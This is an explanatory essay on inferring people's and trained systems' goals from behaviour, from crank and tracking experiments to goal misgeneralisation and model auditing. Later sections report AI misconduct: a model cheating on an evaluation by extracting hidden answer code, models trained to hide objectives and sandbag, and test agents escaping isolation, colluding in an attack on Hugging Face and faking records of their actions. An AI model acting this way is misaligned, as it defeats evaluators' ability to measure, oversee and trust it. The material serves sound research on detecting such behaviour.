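The table also shows that two people can push against each other without either wanting the other to fail. Jarrassé and colleagues simulated a similar pair, who held one object but had different targets. The partners pushed with up to 7 newtons and were still pushing against each other at the end. Jarrassé and colleagues also classify an arm-wrestling robot as co-active, because it only reduced its own error and took no account of its opponent.

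A partner's behaviour can change a lot while their aim stays the same. In another simulation, a teacher and a student moved an object together. Measured by squared force, the teacher put in three quarters as much effort as a hard-working student, but 3.6 times as much as a lazy one. The teacher had the same cost function both times, though someone who measured only the teacher's effort could easily conclude that the teacher had lost patience and taken over.

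### Two people on a crank

In *Initial Studies in Human-Robot-Human Interaction*, Reed, Peshkin and colleagues (2004) introduced a two-handled crank as a laboratory version of jobs such as positioning a long board. They noted that the two people may not have exactly the same goal and may have to negotiate. In *Physical Collaboration of Human-Human and Human-Robot Teams*, Reed and Peshkin (2008) found that pairs reached targets faster than the same people did alone. The partners also pushed against each other with a steady force that did nothing to turn the crank.

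Many participants in these experiments thought their partner was getting in the way. *Perspectives on human-human sensorimotor interactions for the design of rehabilitation robots*, a review of such work, also reports that people found the connection a hindrance even though it improved their performance. They could feel every push that opposed their own, but couldn't directly feel how long the movement would have taken alone. Their complaints therefore don't show that they wanted something other than speed.

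The wasted force is harder to interpret. The partners may have wanted slightly different end points, like the co-active pair in the table. Reed and Peshkin suggest that the partners may instead have been opposing each other as one person tenses opposing muscles, to make an arm stiffer and harder to knock off course. But they also found that pairs could not effectively resist brief disturbances, which such stiffness should have helped them do.

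A pair can also be faster than one person without either partner trying harder. If each person aims at the target with an independent error and the handle goes to the average of the two positions, the typical error falls by about 30%, so the pair can move faster without losing accuracy. The presence of another person can also make people try harder, as the review points out, and an explicit reward for short movement times may have contributed to Reed and Peshkin's result. But the improvement took up to 20 trials to appear. Averaging should help from the first trial, so the partners had probably learned something about working together.

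### A spring between two trackers

In *Two is better than one* (2014), Gowrishankar Ganesh and colleagues connected pairs of people who were tracking the same moving target. Each person held the handle of a separate robot and saw the target and their own cursor, but not their partner's. In some trials, the robots simulated a soft spring between the two hands. When the hands were 1 cm apart, each partner felt a pull of 1.2 newtons towards the other.

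People tracked better while connected, even when their partner was worse. Ganesh and colleagues also reported that connected people became better at tracking alone. The researchers had made the task hard enough to require learning by rotating the cursor's movements by 80 degrees, so that pushing the handle straight ahead sent the cursor to one side.

Beckers, van Asseldonk and van der Kooij (2020), in *Haptic human–human interaction does not improve individual visuomotor adaptation*, repeated the experiment with 80 people in four groups. One group always tracked alone, while another alternated between tracking alone and tracking with a partner. A third also alternated, but the spring connecting the partners was about twice as stiff. The fourth stayed connected from the second block until the last 12 trials. Solo tracking improved by similar amounts in all four groups.

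The spring improved tracking while it was on. With the softer spring, people benefited unless their partner's error was more than about 30% larger than their own. An experimenter who looked only at connected trials would therefore overestimate what people had learned.

Beckers and colleagues offer several reasons why they didn't reproduce the earlier result. They had 20 people in each group, twice as many as Ganesh and colleagues. They also measured each person's improvement from that person's own starting error, rather than from the group's average as Ganesh and colleagues had. When Beckers and colleagues applied the older calculation to their own data, the people who practised alone seemed to have improved more than both groups that alternated. The replication wasn't exact, since the robots had a smaller range and the target followed a different path. Still, it's good evidence that any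 benefit for learning is small or depends on details of the task.

Beckers and colleagues excluded one person in the fourth group, who tracked as well as the others while connected but poorly and erratically afterwards. They suggest this person had relied too much on the spring or was less motivated to do the task alone. The first would be a lack of skill and the second a different aim, but the tracking errors fit either explanation.

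It is unlikely that any of the results in this experiment came from participants trying to help or teach their partners. The researchers hid the partners from each other behind a curtain and didn't tell them they were connected. They told participants only that they would feel outside forces that sometimes helped and sometimes disturbed them.

### What the partner's hand gives away

People can't benefit from a worse partner just by letting that partner pull them around. In *Physically interacting individuals estimate the partner's goal to enhance their movements*, Takagi, Ganesh and colleagues (2017) used tracking data from 18 people in the earlier work to compare four explanations of what passes between partners.

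| Model | What a person tracks | Predicted effect of connection |
|---|---|---|
| No computation | The target they see, while the spring pulls on their hand | Helps the worse partner only |
| Follow the better | The partner's hand when it is nearer the target, otherwise the target | Makes both partners worse |
| Multi-sensory integration | A weighted mix of the target and the partner's hand | Makes both partners worse |
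| Interpersonal goal integration | A weighted mix of the target they see and the target the partner seems to be tracking | Helps both partners |

Both partners improved in the data. Only the last model predicted this, and it also came closest to predicting the size of the improvement. All the models had the same two adjustable parameters, so greater flexibility doesn't explain the last model's better predictions.

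A partner's guess about the target's position can help even if the partner is the worse tracker. Suppose one person's guess is typically wrong by 1 cm and the partner's by 2 cm, and their errors are independent. The best combination gives four times as much weight to the better guess, and its typical error is 0.89 cm, 11% less than the better tracker's alone. The partner's hand is less useful than the partner's guess because it trails behind the target, so a person who follows it copies the delay.

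The difficulty is that the spring reveals where the partner's hand is, but not where the partner wants it to be. The person has to solve a small inverse problem of the kind that researchers solve when they fit cost functions. In a simplified version, the partner pushes with a force

$$\tilde u=-\tilde L(\tilde h-\tilde t)$$

where $\tilde h$ is the position of the partner's hand, $\tilde t$ the target the partner is tracking and $\tilde L$ how hard the partner pushes for each centimetre of error. If the hand is at 20 cm and pushes to the right with 6 newtons, the partner's target is at 23 cm if $\tilde L$ is 2 and at 22 cm if it is 3. The person therefore has to know $\tilde L$ as well.

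Takagi and colleagues' model estimates $\tilde L$ by assuming that the partner is tracking the target the person sees, then uses this estimate to infer more exactly where the partner's target is. This works well when both people have the same target. If the partner were secretly following another one, the model could wrongly attribute the effects of that different aim to an unusual way of pushing.

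Here, "goal" also refers only to where the partner seems to think the target is at that moment, not to the partner's reason for tracking it.

Other explanations are still possible. *Human-machine-human interaction in motor control and rehabilitation*, a later review, mentions that a connection may smooth out a person's erratic movements, or that partners may divide the work without realising it. The benefit doesn't appear in every task. In *On the Role of Physical Interaction on Performance of Object Manipulation*, Mojtahedi, Fu and Santello (2017) asked pairs to balance an object together and found that only the partner who had done worse alone gained from the connection.

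### Replacing the partner with a robot

Takagi and colleagues next built their preferred model into a robot and connected it to 12 people. They varied how well the robot tracked, making it better than, similar to or worse than the average person. People improved with all three versions of the robot, including the worst, whose error was 3.5 cm larger than the human average. These improvements did not differ significantly from those people get with human partners.

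This shows that a partner following the model's rule is enough to produce the benefit, but human partners might follow a different rule that helps just as much. There could also be a real difference that a study of only 12 people was too small to detect.

People's improvement with the robot also doesn't establish that they were working out its target. The robot inferred the human's target and used it to improve its own tracking, so the spring may simply have pulled the human more accurately. A useful comparison would be a robot that tracked equally poorly but ignored its partner. If people still improved with that robot, they would probably be getting information from its movements. If they didn't, the original robot's inference would be the more likely source of the benefit.

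The experiment also compared how well people learned. People who had practised with a human or with the robot made smaller errors alone than 10 people who had only practised alone. Beckers and colleagues' later result makes this finding less convincing. The method also weakens it, because the researchers fitted a learning curve with three adjustable parameters to only five trials alone for each member of a human pair.

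A robot can also pass for a person without getting the usual behaviour from its partner. Pairs on the crank often specialise, with one person doing more of the speeding up and the other more of the slowing down. In *Replicating Human-Human Physical Interaction*, Reed, Patton and Peshkin (2007) programmed a robot to play one of these roles and expected people to take up the other. Participants believed they were working with a human but didn't specialise. Reed and colleagues concluded that human partners must negotiate in some very subtle way. Participants may not have specialised because the robot copied only the result of that negotiation.

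Takagi and colleagues' robot improved people's performance as much as a human partner did, while the robot on the crank led people to believe that a person was at the other handle. Neither result shows what the person was trying to achieve. Testing that would require a situation in which two possible aims call for different movements, such as when the robot suddenly starts following another target. A person who wanted only to stay on their own target should resist the robot, while one who cared about both errors should give way a little.

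### When the machine helps to steer

Engineers who design machines that share control with a person want to know the person's cost function so that the machine can predict what the person will do. They usually estimate it from people working alone. In *Evaluating Human Behavior in Manual and Shared Control via Inverse Optimization*, Inga, Eitel and colleagues tested whether the estimate still holds when a machine helps.

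They asked 42 people to use a steering wheel to keep a marker on a moving line for four minutes without help, and for another four minutes while a motor also turned the wheel. The order was random. The motor gave only slight assistance and could not have followed the line perfectly by itself. The researchers then took a short stretch of each run, the same for everyone, and fitted the cost function

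$$J=\sum_k\left[q\,e_k^2+R\,u_k^2\right]$$

where $e_k$ is the error in the wheel's angle at moment $k$ and $u_k$ is the person's torque, or turning force. They set $R$ to 1, so $q$ is how much the person cares about error relative to effort. (They also allowed for a penalty on the wheel's speed, but it came out as zero for everyone.)

The fitted $q$ changed in the same direction in nearly everyone. The statistical test ranks the changes by size and sums the ranks of those in the less common direction. This sum was only 3, so at most two of the 42 people changed in that direction, and only slightly. The researchers present one person's movements in detail. For this person, the wheel turned in much the same way with and without the machine's help, but the person's torque clearly differed. The cost function fitted without the machine predicted the angle acceptably, but not the torque.

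Inga and colleagues conclude that designers should fit cost functions to people who are already sharing control. That seems right for predicting torque. But they also say that the person's cost function changed, and it's less clear that what people wanted changed too.

The fit includes the machine's torque, so the researchers didn't simply credit the person with the machine's work. However, the fit treats that torque as a signal the person can't influence. The real machine responded to the position of the wheel, and a person might learn that it pushes harder when the wheel is further off. Slacking would then reduce accuracy less than the model assumes.

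Suppose that one unit of torque turns a wheel by one degree, and that the person's task is to hold it at 10 degrees. The person always minimises $6e^2+u^2$, where $e$ is the error in degrees and $u$ is the person's torque. The machine adds $k$ units of torque for every degree of error, with $k=1$. If the person understands this, their best torque is $6e/(1+k)$, or $3e$. A researcher who treats the machine's torque as fixed will infer that $q$, the weight on squared error, is 3 instead of 6.

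| Situation | Person's torque | Error (degrees) | Fitted $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 8.6 | 1.4 | 6 |
| Machine, whose help the person treats as fixed | 7.5 | 1.25 | 6 |
| Machine, which the person expects to respond to errors | 6 | 2 | 3 |

The person in the last row seems to care half as much about accuracy, but wants the same thing as before. We can't tell whether this happened in the experiment. People may really have cared less once they felt the machine was partly responsible, or they may have resisted the machine because they disliked the wheel moving in their hands.

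Varying the strength of the machine's help could help show whether a person has kept the same aim or stopped caring. If people keep the same aim and know how the machine responds, the fitted $q$ in this example should be $6/(1+k)$, which is 3 at $k=1$ and 2 at $k=2$. With a motor that plays back a recorded torque, and so can't respond to errors, $q$ should stay at 6. We wouldn't expect this pattern from a person who had stopped caring.

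Even without a machine, the fitted numbers are difficult to interpret as aims. Inga, Köpf and colleagues, in *Individual Human Behavior Identification Using an Inverse Reinforcement Learning Method*, had earlier given five people the same instructions and obtained values of $q$ from 14 to 29. They took higher values as a sign of greater skill. That may be correct, but $q$ in the formula represents how much someone dislikes errors, so a skilled person and an anxious one could get the same value. The fits were also too imprecise to support fine distinctions. The cost function fitted to the third person, with a $q$ of 24, predicted the first person's movements slightly better than the one fitted to the first person, with a $q$ of 29.

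### Playing cards with an AI

Someone who works with an AI system may also care what it is like to work with. A 2021 experiment with the card game Hanabi is a good example, although its AI players are now old. In Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. They all receive the same score, so they have no reason to compete under the rules.

In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had people play Hanabi with two AI teammates without telling them which was which. One followed rules that a programmer had written. The other had learned by playing many games, using a method intended to help it work with unfamiliar partners. The teams' scores didn't differ significantly, but people clearly preferred the rule-based teammate and generally had a poor opinion of the learned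 one.

Players who cared only about the score and knew how each teammate affected it should have been roughly indifferent between teammates. They may also have wanted a teammate who made sense to them and understood their hints. But they rated the rule-based player more highly on nearly all the questions, which covered performance as well as trust and teamwork, so some may have wanted only a high score and wrongly believed that this teammate was better at getting one.

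### Programming with an AI

The same uncertainty arises in paid work. METR, an organisation that mainly measures what AI models can do, ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The developers worked on large software projects they knew well, and listed 246 tasks that needed doing. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI tools.

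The developers took 19% longer on tasks when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Before starting, they had expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%.

Speed may not have been the developers' main aim, so the 19% doesn't show that they were bad at pursuing it. METR paid them $150 an hour, so they earned no more for finishing a task early. They were also working on their own projects, where they would have to deal with any poor code later. And some may have found supervising an AI more pleasant than writing everything themselves.

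Suppose a developer uses one unit of effort a minute when working alone and 0.7 units when working with AI. A task that takes 100 minutes alone and 119 minutes with AI then requires 100 units of effort alone but only about 83 with AI. A developer who would spend 19 more minutes to save 17 units of effort is right to use the AI. Most of the developers kept using the main tool after the trial, which fits this explanation.

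The developers' use of AI also fits a simpler explanation, that they wanted to save time and thought the AI was doing so. Their estimates make this quite plausible. A person who knowingly trades time for comfort should notice that the work is taking longer, unless comfort makes time seem to pass more quickly. METR could have distinguished between the two explanations by telling developers their measured times and checking whether they kept using AI for the same kinds of task.

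*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) describes the results of a larger trial that METR started in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial took part again, and this time their tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI. For 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less. The confidence intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both included no effect.

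METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit, because developers were avoiding having to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial for this reason. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks in case they had to do them without AI. METR had also reduced the pay to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged other developers.

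The missing tasks make speed harder to measure, but they are also evidence of what the developers wanted. Giving up paid work to avoid doing a task by hand is a stronger sign of preference than a survey answer. It still doesn't show whether they were trying to save time or effort, because a developer who expected AI to halve the time and one who hated that kind of work would both have left the task off the list.

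## Trained agents whose score and objective come apart

Several experiments show that a trained agent may not aim for exactly what its training rewarded, even though its aims come from that training.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes four things that "the objective" of a trained system could mean. The designers' intention is what they want the system to do. The training reward is the formula that the training process uses to choose between versions of the system. The behavioural objective is what the system appears to pursue, judging only from its behaviour. The mesa-objective is the internal criterion the system uses to rank possible actions, if it works by searching through them and picking the highest-ranked one. Many systems don't search like this, such as a bottle cap, which keeps water in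 a bottle because a person designed it well.

Formally, the behavioural objective is the reward that a perfect method of inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that no method can do this from behaviour alone, so the behavioural objective always depends partly on the observer's assumptions. By this definition, even the bottle cap has the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, which is as empty an explanation as giving a person a reward of 1 for whatever they do.

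Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that seeks red things because every door it had to reach in training was red, much like the machine that followed bright spots instead of asterisks. This failure, goal misgeneralisation, differs from reward hacking, in which a system satisfies the measure without producing the result the designers wanted. A cleaning robot that gets its reward when its camera sees no dirt could hack the reward by covering the camera. If the reward correctly counted the dirt removed, but all the dirt in training lay along the walls, the robot might learn to patrol walls and ignore a spill in the middle of the room. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the training reward itself helps to separate the two cases:

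| Failure | Training reward in the new situation | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | High | Competent |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Low | Competent |
| Lack of skill | Low | Incompetent |

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only reaching the coin earned points, and it earned 10. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers then moved it to random reachable places. The agent still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

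The score alone is a misleading guide to what an agent is trying to do. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that an agent trained in the same way collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. This is weak evidence that the agent wanted the coin and was only moderately good at getting it, because a baseline agent collected it in 55.50% of levels. The coin often lies on the way to the end, and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. The trained agent also ran straight past coins it could have collected.

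Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit the coin by accident if the coin were invisible. Their agent hit the coin somewhat more often than that, so the coin may have weakly influenced its behavior after all.

Moving the coin resembles Powers's test with disturbances. An agent controlling its distance from the coin should have changed its route, and this one didn't. However, Powers also checked that his subjects could sense the quantity they were controlling. An agent that has only ever seen coins beside a wall may not recognise one in the open. Putting the coin next to a wall halfway along the level would help test this.

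If the coin was not the goal, the agent might have been trying to move right or to reach the tall wall at the end. To tell these apart, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right.

The agent's internals suggested a different objective. The training method uses an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no clear difference. In levels with the permeable wall, the estimate was highest just before the agent reached the wall. A researcher looking only at the critic would have expected the agent to stop there. So even full access to a system doesn't guarantee a single answer about its objective, because different parts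 of it may have learned different things.

More varied training reduces the problem. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, Langosco and colleagues' agents went for the coin much more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeats the experiment, reports that scattering the training coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find coins anywhere. Varying the levels is like observing a person in a second environment, which can reveal their reward, except that it also changes what the agent learns. But in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

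In some cases, only the designer can say whether the agent made a mistake. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that was a mistake depends on whether the designer wanted the agent to find lines or yellow objects, and the training reward is consistent with both.

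In another game, an agent seemed to treat a means as an end. It collected keys and used them to open chests, and only the chests earned a reward. If a training level has 5 keys and 10 chests, every key can open a chest, so collecting all the keys is a good plan. In a test level with 10 keys and 5 chests, half the keys are useless, but the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before it opened the last chest. Langosco and colleagues describe it as having learned to collect keys. But it may have valued only chests and never had reason to notice that there can be more keys than it needs. Its behaviour fits either a strange goal or a mistaken belief, as did that of the people whose cursors stopped short of their targets.

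### Measuring whether there is a goal at all

Calling the CoinRun agent competent takes some judgement, since a system can behave oddly because it has no goal outside its training levels. Langosco and colleagues tried to make the distinction precise by comparing two explanations of a system's path. In the first, an agent is heading for some goal, and they average over the possible goals. In the second, a "device" is following an arbitrary rule. By their definition, a system has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward but the first explanation makes its path more probable than the second does.

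They calculated this for a small grid in which the only possible goals were the accessible squares. The calculation gave a 99.99% probability that an agent was pursuing a goal if it walked to the square where its goal used to be, and the same probability if it found the goal wherever it was. The probability was 7% for an agent that had memorised a single route and got stuck when its starting point changed. Listing the possible goals and deciding beforehand how likely each one is would be much harder in a bigger world, and the researchers admit that the calculation soon becomes impractical.

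*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure of how goal-directed a system is towards a goal the researcher has already guessed. For each possible average level of success at that goal, the method takes the most random behavior that achieves it. It then finds which of these behaviors best predicts the system's actual choices. The more this prediction improves on random guessing, the higher the system scores.

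Suppose an agent comes to a fork many times and goes right 90% of the time. The measure can be at most one bit for a choice between two options.

| Guessed goal | Coin always on the right | Coin equally often on either side |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the coin | 0.53 bits | 0 bits |
| Going right | 0.53 bits | 0.53 bits |

The measure can't distinguish between the two goals in the first column, and no measure based on those choices could do so. It helps only after someone moves the coin. It also conflates skill with aim, because an agent that strongly wants the coin but often makes mistakes at the fork gets a low value.

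An agent that avoided the coin 90% of the time would also get 0.53 bits for "getting the coin", because the levels of success include very low ones. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests making the value negative for any agent that does worse than chance. This is sensible, but it assumes that agents are trying to succeed, which Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour can't prove.

### Finding an objective that someone planted

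A method is easier to judge when somebody knows the right answer, as researchers did when they told students to centre a cursor or keep it still. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have an objective involving reward hacking and to conceal it. Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to find it, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In a similar exercise, Jordan Taylor and colleagues found that access to models' inputs and outputs wasn't enough to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

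These games are hard to repeat because the players can't forget the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI model as the investigator and gave it 56 target models. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each one either by training the model on conversations that demonstrated it or by training it on documents that described it. They also trained the models not to confess, using two methods, one of which explicitly penalised confessions. The investigator could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if another model judged any of them to be right.

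| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the target continue varied pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| Having the target write what a user might say | 53.2% |
| Supplying varied opening words for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Reports from a general-purpose auditing program | 30.9% |
| Altering the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools relied on a helper model to produce many different prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it did no better than with chat alone.

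Access to the target's internals helped less than one might expect. The five tools that used internal activity raised the average success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest set of targets, but slightly lowered it on targets trained with penalties not to confess. They sometimes made a large difference in particular cases. For example, the investigator found scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting alone, and in 8 of 16 when it could also see which concepts were active inside the model. Some of the tools that didn't look inside did even better on this behaviour.

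A behaviour that appears only in certain situations is hard to find without creating those situations. Some targets gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The investigator rarely noticed this in conversation. When it had the target write users' messages, the imaginary users claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator found the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts this way.

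The investigator sometimes had the evidence but misread it. Some targets became drastically more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. The auditing program's reports described this directly, but the investigator took it for ordinary flattery. The people who watched the film of the knotted rubber band made a similar mistake.

How a target was given its hidden behaviour affected the result about as much as the tools did. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded with 51% of the easiest type of target and 22% of the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours. So a failed search is weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour, unless the researchers know which type it resembles. Sheshadri and colleagues think that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than those that emerge more diffusely. Their investigator was a fairly small model, so a better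 one might find more. Several of the planted behaviours are habits of style, which needn't involve any objective.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR (2026) ran into this problem in June during an ordinary evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how many hours a task would take a skilled person if the model completes tasks of that length half the time. But the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested in the same basic setup.

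| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The same attempts can give different time horizons depending on how the experimenter scores cheating. Suppose a model tries ten tasks that each take a person 30 hours. It solves three properly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30% and its time horizon is below 30 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is above 30 hours. If the experimenter discards the attempts where it cheated, the rate is 50% and the horizon is exactly 30 hours.

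METR doesn't consider any of its three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to solve the task properly, when it may have found an easier way to pass. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can pass by any method. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

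This is the earlier problem of telling a lack of skill from a different aim. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions also affect how often models cheat, so it could run the same tasks with a clearer ban on the shortcuts. If the model then solved them properly, it had the skill. Failure wouldn't show that it lacked the skill, because it might not be trying as hard as it could.

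METR instead judged the model's ability from OpenAI's benchmark results and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

METR also found the openness of the misconduct somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would have noticed anything worse. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. This seems right, but it makes a clean record hard for evaluators to interpret, because the model could have either stopped wanting to cheat or become better at hiding it.

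### What the agents in the Hugging Face attack wanted

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. The test asked each agent to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. The test's creators estimated that 30–40% of the target programs could not be broken into that way. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, examine the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, the program that would decide whether they had passed, rather than to steal solutions.

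Part of the evidence is what the agents wrote while they worked. The researchers had AI models label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, with several labels allowed per agent. The models labeled 97 agents as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, 89 as wanting task solutions or records of other attempts, 66 as wanting shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 as wanting to help the other agents. When the models had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%. Greenblatt's (2026) summary for Redwood, which has the same title, also names learning how to trick the scorer as the most common reason.

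The agents' situation supports this reading. They had already worked out how to produce the expected answer for any of their tasks, so another copy of the answers would have been little use. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had got the answer, and they didn't know how to get past that check. Some risked failing their own tasks to learn more about the scorer on behalf of the other agents.

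The agents were wrong about the check. OpenAI hadn't set one up, so they could have passed with what they already had, but they carried on long after that. It is more plausible that they wanted to pass and misunderstood the scorer than that they didn't want to pass. An observer who assumed they knew there was no check would conclude that they couldn't have wanted to pass. If they did want to pass, they were interested in the scorer as a means of doing so, though the agents that gave up their own chances to help others must have had some further reason. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included cooperating with other agents, which could be part of the explanation.

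Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack. They didn't have time to check the motive labels carefully, and they think the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and Wijk calls its analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* (September 2026). The same article reports that OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited it to the week of the attack.

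The records had flaws too, since agents had faked the record of some of their actions in at least 7% of the transcripts, although all the cases the researchers found were obvious small tests. These problems don't make the conclusion unlikely. The finding that nearly all the agents were interested in the scorer could hold even if quite a few labels were wrong, but the split between 60% and 30% is much less secure.

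### Rerunning a model and reading its reasons

Researchers could check the conclusion that the agents wanted information about the scorer by putting copies of them in a sealed imitation of the test and giving half of the copies a full description of how the scorer works. If the conclusion is right, the copies given the description should lose interest in the attack. If the agents were looking for credentials or simply following other agents, those copies should join as before.

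Researchers can restart a model from exactly the same point hundreds of times, with one detail changed and no effects of fatigue or practice. This is impossible with people, who would remember the first attempt. Researchers can also retrain a model on slightly different data, as Langosco and colleagues did with their coins, or change its internal activity while it works. Wijk and colleagues could do none of this with the main model in the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to ask whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs caused the behaviour.

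Rerunning a model doesn't remove every problem experimenters have with human subjects. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. A model that recognises a test may behave as it thinks the testers want, much like Orne's "good subjects", and it will do so in every rerun that looks like a test.

Researchers can also read the reasoning that many models write down before they act. This is better than asking people afterwards, when they may have forgotten their reasons or want to make a good impression. OpenAI tries not to train its models on this text, to reduce their incentive to hide anything in it. But a written reason can be false, incomplete or irrelevant to what the model does. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered the internal activity of the models they were testing to make them more honest, the models often confessed to faults they didn't have. Agents in the Hugging Face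 attack often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical, but this very rarely stopped them. Anyone who inferred their priorities from those remarks would have expected most of them not to take part.

A stated reason is more convincing if it correctly predicts what the agent does when circumstances change. Suppose an agent writes that it is joining an attack to learn about the scorer, and researchers rerun it with that information already supplied. If the agent now stays out, the reason was probably real. If it still joins but gives a different reason, the first was more likely an excuse.

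## Systems that learn an objective from human behaviour

Companies that train language models want answers that people find useful, but nobody can write down a formula for usefulness. So they usually show people pairs of answers, record which one each person prefers, and use these choices to fit a reward model, a program that scores answers. Further training then makes the language model more likely to write answers with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Like the laboratory experiments, it depends on inferring what people want from what they do.

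### From choices to rewards

Most reward models use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answer A has a reward of $r_A$ and answer B a reward of $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

When two options have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. If one option's reward is higher by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, its chance is 88%. Adding 10 to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged because they depend only on the differences between rewards. To fit the model, a computer adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the formula as a local approximation, not a claim that human values are single numbers.

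Suppose raters compare many pairs of equally good answers and choose the longer one 73% of the time. The fitted model gives the longer answer an extra point. The raters may like detail. They may also have had thirty seconds for each pair, been unable to check either answer, and taken length as a sign of effort. The figure would also be 73% if half of them read carefully and split evenly, while the other half hurried and chose the longer answer 96% of the time.

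The extra point can also reverse comparisons between answers that aren't equally good. Suppose people would prefer one answer to another 65% of the time if both were the same length, which corresponds to a reward lead of 0.62. If the other answer is longer, it gains a point and its reward is 0.38 higher, so training on these rewards favours the worse answer.

Collecting more ratings from the same hurried people makes the estimate more precise without removing any consistent bias caused by hurrying. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) likewise argues that if psychological strain shifts raters' choices in a consistent direction, averaging doesn't remove the shift. The argument is mathematical, and testing whether strain has this effect would require data on individual raters or a controlled experiment.

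Analysts can estimate the effect of answer length separately. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) does this for votes in a French arena where users compare language models, by adding differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula. Analysts can then compare models as if their answers were equally long. This correction is right if voters favoured longer answers because they were hurried, but it discards a real preference if they wanted the detail.

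### When the model of the person is wrong

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that people choose better options more often, with some random error. Inverse reinforcement learning often makes the same assumption about sequences of actions. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a nearly correct model of a person leads to a nearly correct estimate of the reward.

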